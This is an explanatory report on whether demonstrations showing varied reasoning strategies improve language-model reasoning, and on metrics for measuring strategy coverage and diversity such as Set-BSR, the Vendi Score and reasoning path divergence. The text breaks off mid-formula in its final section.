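# Do demonstrations of varied reasoning strategies improve language-model reasoning, and how can their coverage be measured?

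## What does it mean for demonstrations to cover different reasoning strategies?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It often solves a problem better if its user first shows it demonstrations, which are a few other problems with their solutions. The choice of demonstrations matters a good deal, and one proposal is to pick solutions that use different reasoning strategies. The idea is that a model shown several strategies should do better than one shown the same strategy several times. To test this, researchers have to decide when two solutions use different strategies, and they have used different criteria.

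### Demonstrations and how people choose them

With in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, describe how the worked examples and the new question go into one string of text, which the model continues to produce its answer. Each worked example is a demonstration, and the new question is the query. For reasoning tasks, a demonstration normally includes a chain of thought, the written steps between the question and the answer.

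Demonstrations can also serve as fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make similar solutions more likely, so the prompt no longer has to include the demonstrations. Reasoning models have had another kind of training, usually reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and they write out long reasoning before they answer. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, name OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) as the milestones.

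A user can put one fixed set of demonstrations before every query, or have a program retrieve a new set from a pool for each query. Ke and colleagues say that using a fixed set is the convention but works poorly when queries differ a lot. They find that retrieval methods have two main goals, similarity to the query and diversity within the set. Demonstrations used for fine-tuning can't be chosen for each query, because training ends before the query arrives.

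Retrieval by similarity usually relies on embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Nearest-neighbour selection picks the demonstrations whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's embedding.

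Researchers often draw several answers to the same problem from a model and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that spreads its attempts over several methods may have a higher pass@16 even if its pass@1 is no higher.

### One problem, four solutions

Take the problem of finding the minimum of x² − 4x + 7. Here are four correct solutions.

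- Completing the square: x² − 4x + 7 = (x − 2)² + 3. A square is never below zero, so the minimum is 3, at x = 2.
- The derivative: the slope of the curve is 2x − 4, which is zero at x = 2. The curve opens upward, so this is its lowest point, and the value there is 4 − 8 + 7 = 3.
- The vertex formula: a parabola ax² + bx + c that opens upward is lowest at x = −b/(2a). Here that is 4/2 = 2, and the value is 4 − 8 + 7 = 3.
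- Completing the square, reworded: "Our expression is just x − 2 multiplied by itself, with 3 left over. Nothing squared can drop below zero, so we can never get under 3."

Most readers would count three methods. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes that judgement. For a problem Q, let R be the set of all correct reasoning paths. An equivalence relation r ~ r′ holds when two paths in R "have equivalent semantics". This relation divides R into classes R₁, …, Rₘ, with each path in exactly one class. Each class is a reasoning strategy for Q, and the set of classes is the problem's strategy set.

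The definition doesn't specify which differences of meaning matter, and the number of strategies depends on that choice. Wu and colleagues offer a coarse relation, based on the general idea of each solution, and a fine one, based on its concrete steps. In their example, two solvers solve the equation √(x + 9) + √(25 − x) = 8. One squares the whole sum at once, while the other first moves one root to the other side and then squares. Both get x = 0 and x = 16. They used one strategy under the coarse relation, the algebraic removal of roots, and two under the fine relation. Similarly, the four solutions to the quadratic problem use two strategies under a coarse relation that separates only algebra from calculus, and three under a finer one. Counting differences in phrasing would give four, which is too many because two of the solutions differ only in wording.

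The vertex formula shows a further difficulty with sorting solutions into classes. It resembles completing the square, because completing the square on the general quadratic is a standard way to prove it. It also resembles the derivative solution, because both compute the same x and substitute it back. But completing the square and taking a derivative don't look much alike. An equivalence relation has to be transitive, meaning that if the first solution matches the second and the second matches the third, then the first matches the third. Human judgements of likeness need not be transitive, so any sorting into clean classes has to draw a boundary somewhere that a reasonable person might not.

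Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, sort solutions differently, by the decisive move that gives the argument its form. One of their competition problems is to count the towers eight cubes high that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A solver can observe that each tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, which gives 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. Or the solver can split the towers by the colour of the cube left out and add 280 + 420 + 560. A model instead started from all 6,561 colourings and subtracted those that use too many cubes of some colour. This solution was coded as a split by colour, though one could defend calling it a third strategy.

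Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two solutions as different if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, how they set up the problem, or the viewpoint they take. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, have a language model group solutions by strategy and steer it to consider both low-level and high-level structure, which should split solutions more finely.

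*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tags each solution with strategies from a library of 30 templates, typically three to five per solution, instead of assigning it to one exclusive class. Two solutions can then share one strategy and differ in another, which fits long solutions better than a single label does. Tags also apply across problems, whereas the definition of Wu and colleagues and the labels of Yang and colleagues apply only within one problem. A demonstration in a prompt nearly always solves a different problem from the query, so saying that the two use the same strategy requires labels that apply to both problems.

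### Four kinds of variety

A set of demonstrations can vary in its questions, in the operations its solutions perform, in its strategies and in its wording. These come apart easily, as pairs of solutions to minimum problems show:

| Pair of demonstrations | Question | Arithmetic operations | Strategy | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing the square on x² − 4x + 7, and the reworded version | same | same | same | different |
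| The derivative and the vertex formula, both on x² − 4x + 7 | same | same | different | different |
| Completing the square on x² − 4x + 7 and on x² − 6x + 11, in the same phrases | different | same | same | nearly the same |
| Completing the square on x² − 4x + 7 and on 3x² + 12x + 5, in the same phrases | different | different | same | nearly the same |

The derivative and the vertex formula require the same arithmetic, halving 4 and then evaluating the expression at 2. The last pair differs in arithmetic because the solver must factor out 3 before completing the square.

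The distinction matters because the kinds of variety that are easy to produce are often the wrong ones. A model can rephrase a solution endlessly, and a text measure may count each new phrasing as variety. Lee and colleagues give a real example with three solutions. Two use the discriminant of a quadratic but handle the algebra differently. The third uses another mechanism, but its notation is close to that of one of the first two. Standard measures scored the two discriminant solutions as more diverse than the pair with similar notation.

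Collecting many solutions doesn't guarantee many strategies either. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, started from a dataset with 16 long solutions per problem and kept 1,600 problems that still had at least ten after filtering. A language-model judge found that for 58% of these problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. That figure depends on what counts as one strategy, but Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they drew 500 solutions per problem from GPT-4o-mini on competition problems, the most common strategy often accounted for more than twice as many solutions as all the others together. Even a dataset of a million distinct questions may teach only one way of answering each. Ju and colleagues distinguish variety between problems from variety among the solutions to one problem, and point out that most work on fine-tuning data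 has pursued variety between problems.

### Diversity and coverage

The diversity of a set of demonstrations is how much they differ from one another, which depends only on the set. Coverage is the share of some target that the set contains, so it is undefined until someone specifies the target.

Suppose the demonstrations are the first three solutions above, and the query asks for the minimum of |x − 1| + |x − 2| + |x − 4|. Orney and colleagues measure diversity as the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of demonstrations, so this set scores 1, the highest possible. But none of the demonstrations helps much, because the expression has no square to complete, its graph is not a parabola, and its slope is never zero (it jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 2). Treating the terms as distances on a line, or going through the intervals one by one, gives the minimum of 3 at x = 2. Three demonstrations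 that all went through intervals would cover the query but score only 1/3 for diversity.

Real models show the same gap on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues asked four models to solve 80 competition problems in as many ways as they could, and compared the output with 217 strategies from human solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 152 distinct valid strategies and GPT-5.4 produced 151. Yet GPT-5.4 covered slightly more of the human list, 59.9% against 59.0%, because some of the strategies each model found were not on it. These figures describe strategies the models produced, not demonstrations they were given. The human list is also incomplete, so coverage of it doesn't count good methods that it lacks.

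The distinction between coverage and diversity in selecting demonstrations goes back at least to Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*. They worked on semantic parsing, which translates a plain-language request into a formal program. One of their approaches predicts which pieces of program the query will need and picks demonstrations that contain them. The other, which they call "diversity without coverage", picks demonstrations that are relevant to the query but different from each other.

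Gupta and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without coverage. The query is to add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow. The most similar demonstrations add a meeting with Jim tomorrow or an appointment with Jim for tomorrow. Neither shows how to look up a manager, but a less similar request about Doug and his boss next week shows how to do this.

The meeting request needs all of its pieces at once, so a set of demonstrations that omits one leaves part of the answer uncovered. Mathematics problems often lack this requirement. Finding the minimum of x² − 4x + 7, for example, takes only one of the three strategies, so demonstrating the other two isn't strictly necessary. Evidence from semantic parsing therefore applies better to problems whose solutions combine several kinds of steps than to problems that can be solved in several alternative ways.

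### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The weakest form of the hypothesis is that varied sets of demonstrations work better than repetitive ones. *Legal2LogicICL* (2026), which presents a system for turning legal cases into logical formulas, similarly argues that diverse demonstrations help a model generalise because they cover more of the structures it may have to produce. A fair test would change only the strategies and keep the number, length and correctness of the demonstrations equal, and preferably their questions too. This form of the hypothesis would be wrong if four solutions by one method then worked as well as four solutions by four methods.

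The one remaining defense of the hypothesis is that a varied set might lose because it contains methods the model can't carry out. Liang and colleagues found that a strategy can appear in a correct solution and still fail to help a particular model when the model receives it as guidance. The hypothesis would then cover only variety among usable methods, which makes it harder to apply because someone must first identify those methods.

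A stronger form of the claim is that varied sets beat sets chosen by semantic similarity, the method people actually use. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that retrieval by similarity fails on reasoning tasks because similar questions need not call for compatible procedures. "Find the roots of x² − 4x + 7" is almost word for word the question about the minimum, but its natural solution computes the discriminant, 16 − 28 = −12, and concludes that there are no real roots. The failure of nearest-neighbour selection would not by itself show that variety helps, since demonstrations that all used the query's own method might do better than either. If nearest-neighbour selection matched or beat a varied set of the same size from the same pool, that would count against this stronger claim.

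The strongest version of the claim is that variety helps on out-of-distribution queries, which differ in source or type from every demonstration. Levy and colleagues argue that when no demonstration is similar enough to the query, choosing by similarity helps little, and a varied set is more likely to contain the parts needed for the answer. The claim is more plausible when a demonstrated method can solve the new question than when the question, like the sum of distances, needs a method that no demonstration uses. It would be false if varied sets did no better than less varied ones on out-of-distribution queries, even if they did better on familiar ones.

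Such a test has to vary strategies, not just tasks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) illustrates why, in an experiment with reinforcement learning rather than demonstrations. Training on a mixture that included bijective (invertible) functions gave 25.2% accuracy on the hardest out-of-distribution test, compared with 6.0% without them. It also raised the share of answers using a strategy the paper calls "derivation" from 48.0% to 91.6%. Adding the same number of non-bijective functions to the narrower training set did not improve performance, which suggests that the gain did not come from the greater variety of functions alone.

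## Why might varied examples help a model reason?

Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that a language model can pick up one step of a solution from one demonstration and another from a different one, so a set that shows more steps is more useful. The other is a mathematical model in which two overlapping demonstrations lead to a worse prediction than two that don't overlap, even if all of them are equally similar to the query. Both explanations concern skills, which a solution needs together, whereas strategies are mostly alternatives to each other, so neither explanation applies to strategies without changes.

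### Combining steps from separate demonstrations

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, tested whether models can combine partial demonstrations into reasoning that no single demonstration shows in full. Their simplest task is to join the last letters of two words, so that "Bill Gates" gives "ls". A complete demonstration names the last letter of each word and then joins the letters. They made two incomplete versions, one with blanks replacing the extracted letters and one with blanks in the joining step. Each prompt contained four demonstrations of one version, four of the other, or two of each.

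In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, two people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Each incomplete version hides the coin's state after one of the two turns. Each prompt has eight demonstrations.

The arithmetic experiment used a more natural split. Its demonstrations came from GSM, a set of grade-school word problems, and their solutions used either only addition or only multiplication. The models were tested on 1,150 problems that need both operations. Each prompt had eight demonstrations of one type or four of each, and the scores are averages over four random draws.

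| Task | Model | First step hidden, or addition only | Second step hidden, or multiplication only | Half of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | OPT | 11.0 | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Letters | davinci | 16.0 | 49.5 | 56.5 |
| Letters | text-davinci-001 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| Coins | OPT | 71.0 | 84.0 | 93.5 |
| Coins | davinci | 88.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| Coins | text-davinci-001 | 61.5 | 99.0 | 100 |
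| Arithmetic | OPT | 6.8 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Arithmetic | davinci | 13.5 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Arithmetic | text-davinci-001 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Arithmetic | text-davinci-002 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 52.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. OPT is an open model from Meta, and the other three are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, all long since superseded.

The letter results are the best evidence that models combine steps from different demonstrations. With the mixed prompt, text-davinci-001 scored 82.0, close to the 85.0 it reached with complete demonstrations. But a model could also work out the missing step from the same demonstration, because the joining sentence still names the extracted letters when they are left out, and both versions keep the final answer. The strongest model, text-davinci-002, scored 100 on letters and coins whichever step was missing, so it didn't need the demonstrations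 that included that step.

Part of the benefit also comes from the form of the explanation. When Ye and colleagues filled the letter demonstrations with wrong letters, text-davinci-001 still scored 67.5, about the same as when they blanked out the joining step. It scored 10.5 without any explanation.

The gain on arithmetic is small. For text-davinci-002, the mixed prompt beat the better of the other two by 1.7 points, or about 20 of the 1,150 problems. The standard error of a single score near 50% on that many problems is about 1.5 points. The mixed prompt scored highest for all four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the four comparisons use the same test problems, so they aren't independent.

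Even if the gain is real, it may not come from combining skills shown in different examples. A model that solves half of these problems after seeing only multiplication examples can clearly add already. Perhaps a prompt with only addition examples biases the model towards adding, and a mix of addition and multiplication examples removes that bias.

Neither probe varies reasoning strategies in the sense used in this report. In the letter and coin tasks, every demonstration follows the same method with a different part missing. In the arithmetic task, the questions and operations vary.

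### When separate skills interfere

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) invented symbols for simple word operations, so that a model has to learn them from the prompt. An asterisk might mean "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash "swap the two words". A query with both symbols around "Rich Humble" should then give "Proud Poor". The prompts contained some demonstrations of each operation alone and a few that combined the two.

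Adding demonstrations that combined two operations improved accuracy, but adding demonstrations of only one operation usually lowered it across 12 open models and nine pairs of operations. Llama-13B's accuracy fell 7.5% on average when the number of single-operation demonstrations rose from 2 to 30 per operation. In many wrong answers, the model had performed only one of the two operations. Models performed an operation alone more often when the prompt contained more demonstrations of it. Writing out the intermediate step in the combined demonstrations didn't fix this problem.

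Labelling the steps mostly fixed the problem. Liu and colleagues rewrote every demonstration as a sequence of three numbered states, with question marks for the states that a single-skill demonstration doesn't show. With 30 demonstrations of each skill and two that combined the skills, Llama-65B scored 75.7%, up from 64.0% with an ordinary chain of thought. Eleven of the 12 models improved.

Their theory gives a reason. If a learner treats a T-step task as one unit, the number of combined demonstrations guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to T. If it knows which step each single-skill demonstration belongs to, the number it needs for each skill grows only with the logarithm of T. A learner that can't tell combined demonstrations from single-skill ones may do badly however the skills are shown, because it mistakes one step for the whole task.

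This may explain why Ye and colleagues got a different result. Their incomplete letter demonstrations keep the full template and leave a blank for the missing step, which is almost the same format Liu and colleagues arrived at. So models can sometimes combine partial demonstrations, but it helps a lot if the prompt shows where each part goes. Ordinary collections of worked solutions don't label the parts this way, apart from occasional phrases like "by the Pythagorean theorem".

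### Skills as zeros and ones

Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, describe each problem more abstractly, as a vector of zeros and ones with a 1 for every skill it needs. For example, an algebra problem might need polynomial multiplication and equation solving, and a geometry problem might need coordinate systems and equation solving.

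The answer to a problem is the sum of the weights of the skills it involves, written y = θ·e, where e is the problem's skill vector and θ holds one fixed weight for each skill. The language model must infer the weights from the demonstrations. If there are fewer demonstrations than skills, infinitely many sets of weights fit the demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model predicts with the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution.

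A small case shows what this does. There are four skills, each with a true weight of 1, and the query is (1,1,0,0), so the correct answer is 2. Suppose the demonstrations are (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1), whose answers are also 2. The minimum-norm weights are always a combination of the demonstration vectors:

a(1,0,1,0) + b(1,0,0,1) = (a + b, 0, a, b)

They have to reproduce both answers, so 2a + b = 2 and a + 2b = 2, which gives a = b = 2/3. The weights are then (4/3, 0, 2/3, 2/3), and the prediction for the query is 4/3. The same calculation for other partners of (1,0,1,0) gives:

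| Second demonstration | Skill that both demonstrations use | Query skills covered | Inferred weights | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,0,0,1) | first | one of two | (4/3, 0, 2/3, 2/3) | 4/3 |
| (0,1,1,0) | third | both | (2/3, 2/3, 4/3, 0) | 4/3 |
| (0,1,0,1) | none | both | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |

Every demonstration here has a cosine similarity of 1/(√2·√2) = 0.5 with the query, so nearest-neighbour selection ranks the pairs equally. A rule that also rewards difference between the demonstrations picks (0,1,0,1) and gets the right answer.

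The pair with (0,1,1,0) still predicts 4/3, even though it covers both of the query's skills. Both of its demonstrations use the third skill, which the query doesn't need, so the minimum-norm solution gives that skill a large share of the weight and the other two too little. In this model, overlap between demonstrations therefore causes the same error whether or not the query needs the shared skill.

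### The two theorems

Xiao and colleagues prove two general results about sets of two demonstrations. In both, the selection rule takes the demonstration most similar to the query and then the one with the highest value of

α × (similarity to the query) + (1 − α) × (difference from the demonstration already chosen),

where difference means 1 minus the cosine similarity. The parameter α sets the trade-off, and α = 1 is plain nearest-neighbour selection. The weights θ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the measure of success is the expected squared error.

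In the first theorem, diversity helps by increasing coverage of the skills a query needs. The smallest case the theorem allows has 800 skills, and the query needs 200 of the first 400. Each demonstration uses 100 of the first 400 and 100 of the rest, so it can contain at most half of the query's skills. Nearest-neighbour selection finds two demonstrations that each reach this maximum, but they can contain the same skills. On average, they share 50 of the query's skills, leaving another 50 uncovered, and 25 of the skills outside the first 400. With this much overlap, the prediction averages about 73. The diversity rule picks two demonstrations that share no skills and together cover all 200 that the query needs. Their prediction averages 100, the same as the correct answer. The theorem holds for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

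The second theorem is meant to show that diversity helps even when coverage is complete. Queries again draw on only half of the skills. Each demonstration has one fewer skill from that half than a query does, plus one extra skill from the other half, so the demonstrations most similar to a query have all but one of its skills. If the query has three skills, the diversity rule picks two demonstrations that leave out different query skills and have different extra skills, and the expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the two demonstrations have the same extra skill, as (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,0) do in the small case, the error is about 0.207.

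But the proof doesn't quite match that description. Nearest-neighbour selection can also return two demonstrations that leave out the same query skill, which makes coverage incomplete and also gives an error of 0.207. If the pool holds each possible demonstration once and ties are broken at random, nearest-neighbour selection for a three-skill query gets the best kind of pair 10 times in 17, a pair with the same extra skill 2 times in 17, and a pair that misses a query skill 5 times in 17. Most of the advantage of diversity in this theorem therefore still comes from coverage, though within the model diversity also has a smaller benefit beyond coverage.

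### Testing the assumptions

The second theorem also requires α to be at least 1 − 1/l, where l is the number of skills in the query. This minimum is 2/3 for three skills and 0.995 for 200, which is close to using similarity alone. Xiao and colleagues set α to 1/2 in their experiments with language models, so the theorem doesn't cover the rule they tested.

The condition is stricter than necessary, since direct calculation shows that any α between 1/2 and 1 (exclusive) picks the same kind of pair. At exactly 1/2, demonstrations that contain most of the query's skills tie with others that contain only one. Below 1/2, the rule always picks a demonstration that contains only one. For a query with four skills, this gives an expected squared error of 0.125, slightly worse than the 0.121 of nearest-neighbour selection. Diversity can therefore help in this model, but too much of it can increase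 the error.

The advantage of the pair without overlap also depends on the weights. In the small case, that pair predicts exactly 2 only because all the weights are equal. With weights (0,0,1,1), the correct answer is 0, and the pair without overlap predicts 1, while the overlapping pair (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1) comes closer with 2/3. Averaged over random weights between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is 1/12 for the pair without overlap and 2/9 for each of the other two pairs, or 2.7 times as much. Much of that gap arises because every skill raises the answer, so predictions from overlapping demonstrations tend to be too low. If the weights were as likely to be negative as positive, the error of the overlapping pairs would be only a third larger than that of the pair without overlap.

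Real prompts usually have more than two demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues ran simulations with four and eight, drawing the queries from the same distribution as the demonstrations, with mixed results. For queries with eight skills, four demonstrations and a pool of 1,000, the diversity rule raised coverage from 61% to 75% and cut the error from 9.55 to 5.47. For queries with three or four skills, both methods reached full coverage; neither was consistently better with four demonstrations, but the diversity rule was clearly better with eight. With eight skills, eight demonstrations and a pool of 2,000, the diversity rule had higher coverage (94% against 81%) but also a larger error (1.75 against 1.19).

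The assumption that a language model behaves like minimum-norm regression rests on studies of much simpler settings. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can carry out standard methods for fitting linear functions. They also found signs that trained transformers do something similar. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) also studies specially trained transformers, using inputs of 20 random numbers. The networks in both studies learned from lists of numbers rather than word problems.

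*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave ordinary pretrained Qwen-3 models up to 49 input-output pairs and asked them to predict the next output. The models' errors were generally close to those of a strong statistical regression method and well below those from copying the output of the nearest known input. This supports the general idea that language models fit functions to their demonstrations. But the inputs had only one to four dimensions and the functions were not linear, so the result provides little evidence for or against the minimum-norm assumption for skill vectors.

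Someone also has to know the skill vectors, but for a real query, the skills are part of the solution the model is supposed to find. In their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues instead used text embeddings, which may not reflect the skills at all. They report that diverse selection raised accuracy on some benchmarks, as do Ye and colleagues, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the internal mechanism is still unclear.

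The model's biggest simplification is that it contains no reasoning. Each demonstration is a skill vector and a number, with no steps in between. Two solutions to one problem by different strategies would have the same answer, and the model cannot represent the difference unless someone codes the strategies as skills.

### Why strategies are different

Treating strategies as skills doesn't work well either. The weights of skills add up, but strategies are usually alternatives, so a model shown two of them still has to choose one.

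Experiments by Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, suggest how that might go. They mixed demonstrations of different tasks in one prompt, such as naming a country's capital and naming its continent, and then gave a query that fitted all of them. The models spread their output probability over the answers to several tasks. Xiong and colleagues describe this roughly as a weighted sum:

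P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

A small model trained from scratch divided its probability about evenly between two tasks when the prompt held equal numbers of demonstrations for each. Large pretrained models divided theirs less evenly. Given 20 demonstrations of each task, Llama-3 70B gave more probability to adding in numerals than to adding in English, French or Spanish.

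If strategies behave like these tasks, the accuracy of a single answer (pass@1) is a weighted average of the strategies' accuracies, so it can't exceed the accuracy of the best strategy. Suppose strategy A solves half of all queries and strategy B solves the other half. A model shown only A, and that always uses it, answers 50% correctly. A model shown both that picks one at random also answers 50% correctly, but its pass@2 is 75%, compared with 50% for the first model, because a second attempt may use the other strategy. Pass@1 rises only if the model can use the query to choose the right strategy, and it could then reach 100%.

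So the case for varied strategies depends on the model's ability to choose among them, which neither Ye and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues tested. Something outside the model can also make the choice. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompts that steer one model into four different strategies. Running all four and then selecting one answer, for instance by majority vote, consistently beat using any one of the prompts alone. Each strategy had its own run, so no prompt had to mix them.

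The skills argument does apply directly to long solutions that combine several strategies, like the ones that Liang and colleagues tagged.

The point about shared extra skills may also carry over, but it supports varying the questions and operations while keeping the strategy the same. If every demonstration completes the square on an expression that begins with a plain x², the demonstrations don't show whether the method requires a coefficient of 1. Adding one with 3x² + 12x + 5 would show that the method also works with other coefficients.

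## How can the coverage of strategies be computed?

Xiao and colleagues could calculate coverage exactly because every problem in their model comes with a list of the skills it needs. Real demonstrations have no such list, so researchers estimate coverage from the wording of the questions, the equations in the solutions, embeddings, or strategy labels that a person or a model assigns. Depending on the measure, the four solutions to the quadratic problem count as anywhere from one to four strategies.

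### Matching the parts of the query

Set-BSR, from Gupta and colleagues, measures how much of the query appears somewhere in the demonstrations. (BSR stands for BERTScore-Recall, an older measure for comparing two texts.) It works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A network gives each token an embedding that depends on its sentence, so "boss" and "manager" get similar vectors when people use them in similar ways. For each query token, a program finds the most similar token in any demonstration. Set-BSR is the weighted average of these best similarities:

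Set-BSR(x, Z) = Σᵢ wᵢ × max(xᵢ·zⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the query's i-th token, and the maximum runs over every token zⱼ of every demonstration in the set Z. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and can either all be equal or be larger for rarer words.

Take the request to add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow. Suppose that only three of its tokens matter, with equal weights, and that the best similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

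| Demonstration | "Jim" | "manager" | "tomorrow" | Score alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Appointment with Jim for tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Meeting with Doug and his boss next week | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Ranking the demonstrations one at a time picks the first two, but together they still score only 0.77. The first and third together score (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0)/3 = 0.97.

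Trying every set would take too long, so Gupta and colleagues build the set greedily. The program starts with the highest-scoring demonstration and keeps adding whichever one raises the score most. When nothing raises it further, the program starts a new cover from zero, and it continues until the prompt is full. This works reasonably well because Set-BSR is submodular, meaning that a demonstration never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set. For submodular measures, the greedy result is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best one. The slowest step is comparing each of the query's L tokens with each of the pool's T tokens, which takes time proportional to L × T × d for embeddings of length d. This is slower than ordinary similarity search but usually adds little to the time needed to run the model.

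A longer demonstration has more tokens to match, so the measure might just favour long texts. *Verb-ICL* (2026) tested this for a similar greedy coverage rule, which it uses to decide which examples people should annotate. Picking the longest examples gave lower accuracy than picking at random on both datasets. The coverage rule beat picking the longest examples by 4.1 and 11.1 points, and the examples it chose were about half as long. Counting shared words instead of comparing embeddings also did worse than the full rule.

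Set-BSR can't distinguish between the four quadratic solutions if the program compares the query with the demonstrations' questions, as similarity retrieval normally does. All four answer the same question, so any selection of them gets the same score.

### Counting equations and operations

Equations are closer to the reasoning than questions are. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, extract all the equations from a set of solutions and calculate

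distinct equations = (number of different equations) / (total number of equations).

This count needs only a program that recognises equations, so it takes almost no compute. It is used to measure "logical diversity", alongside a similar count for runs of one to five words.

The four quadratic solutions contain seven equations as written. The completing-the-square solution has x² − 4x + 7 = (x − 2)² + 3 and x = 2. The derivative solution has x = 2 and 4 − 8 + 7 = 3. The vertex solution has x = −b/(2a), 4/2 = 2 and 4 − 8 + 7 = 3. The reworded solution has none. Five of the seven equations are distinct, so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

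The ratio ranks the pairs of solutions in the wrong order. The two solutions that complete the square contain two different equations in total, so they score 1. The derivative and vertex solutions use different methods but score only 4/5 because they share an equation. Even a single solution scores 1 if it never repeats an equation.

One can also count distinct operation patterns, which record only the sequence of operations in each solution. The derivative and vertex solutions share one pattern, and the two wordings of completing the square share another, so the count is two. This requires converting the prose into operations first, which is easy for grade-school arithmetic but much harder for a proof.

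### Measuring spread with embeddings

The simplest embedding measure is the mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of solutions. If two solutions are identical and a third is unrelated to both, the three distances are 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is 0.67.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that this average becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a large set of k equal groups with nothing in common, two random members differ with probability 1 − 1/k, so the average is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Their alternative, the Vendi Score, is 2, 4 and 8 for the same sets.

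To compute it for n solutions, put the similarity of every pair into an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal. Divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For the two identical solutions and the unrelated one, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give an entropy of about 0.637 and a score of about 1.89. The score can be read as an effective number of dissimilar items. It is below 2 because the two groups differ in size.

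*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula so that users can choose an order, which sets how much rare items count. Lower orders give rare items more weight. The paper recommends a low order for measuring diversity and infinite order for finding duplicates. In the example, the infinite-order score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or 1.5, while scores of very low order approach 2.

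Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, start from a graph in which each solution is a point and similar solutions are linked. If every pair is either the same or different, the number of unique solutions is the number of connected components, the separate clumps of linked points. For graded similarities, they subtract the average eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix from the number of solutions M. But those eigenvalues add up to twice the total weight of the links, so the result is simply

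1 + (M − 1) × (mean pairwise distance).

In the three-solution example it is 2.33. It always ranks sets of equal size in the same order as the mean pairwise distance does, and it loses sensitivity in the same way.

All of these take little compute for a handful of demonstrations. The time to find the eigenvalues for the Vendi Score grows with n³ for n demonstrations, or with d²n if the similarities come from embeddings of length d. Choosing a similarity measure is harder, and Friedman and Dieng leave that choice to the user. If two solutions had a similarity of 1 when they used the same strategy and 0 otherwise, the four quadratic solutions would score 2.83, since one strategy accounts for two of them and two other strategies account for one each. But someone would already have to know which strategy each solution uses to assign these similarities.

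Scores are harder to interpret with ordinary embeddings. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Vendi Score of 13.81 for solutions that a model wrote by following different problem-solving heuristics from the mathematician George Pólya. Solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, scored 10.95. Differences in topic and wording also separate embeddings, so a score of 13.81 doesn't mean the first set contained about 14 strategies.

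### Comparing solutions step by step

Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), from Ju and colleagues, tries to remove some of that surface variation before comparing solutions. A language model, Qwen3-14B, first summarises each solution as a short list of steps, and a second model turns each step into an embedding. The program then takes the solution with fewer steps and finds, for each of its steps, the closest step in the other solution:

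dᵢ = minimum over j of (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

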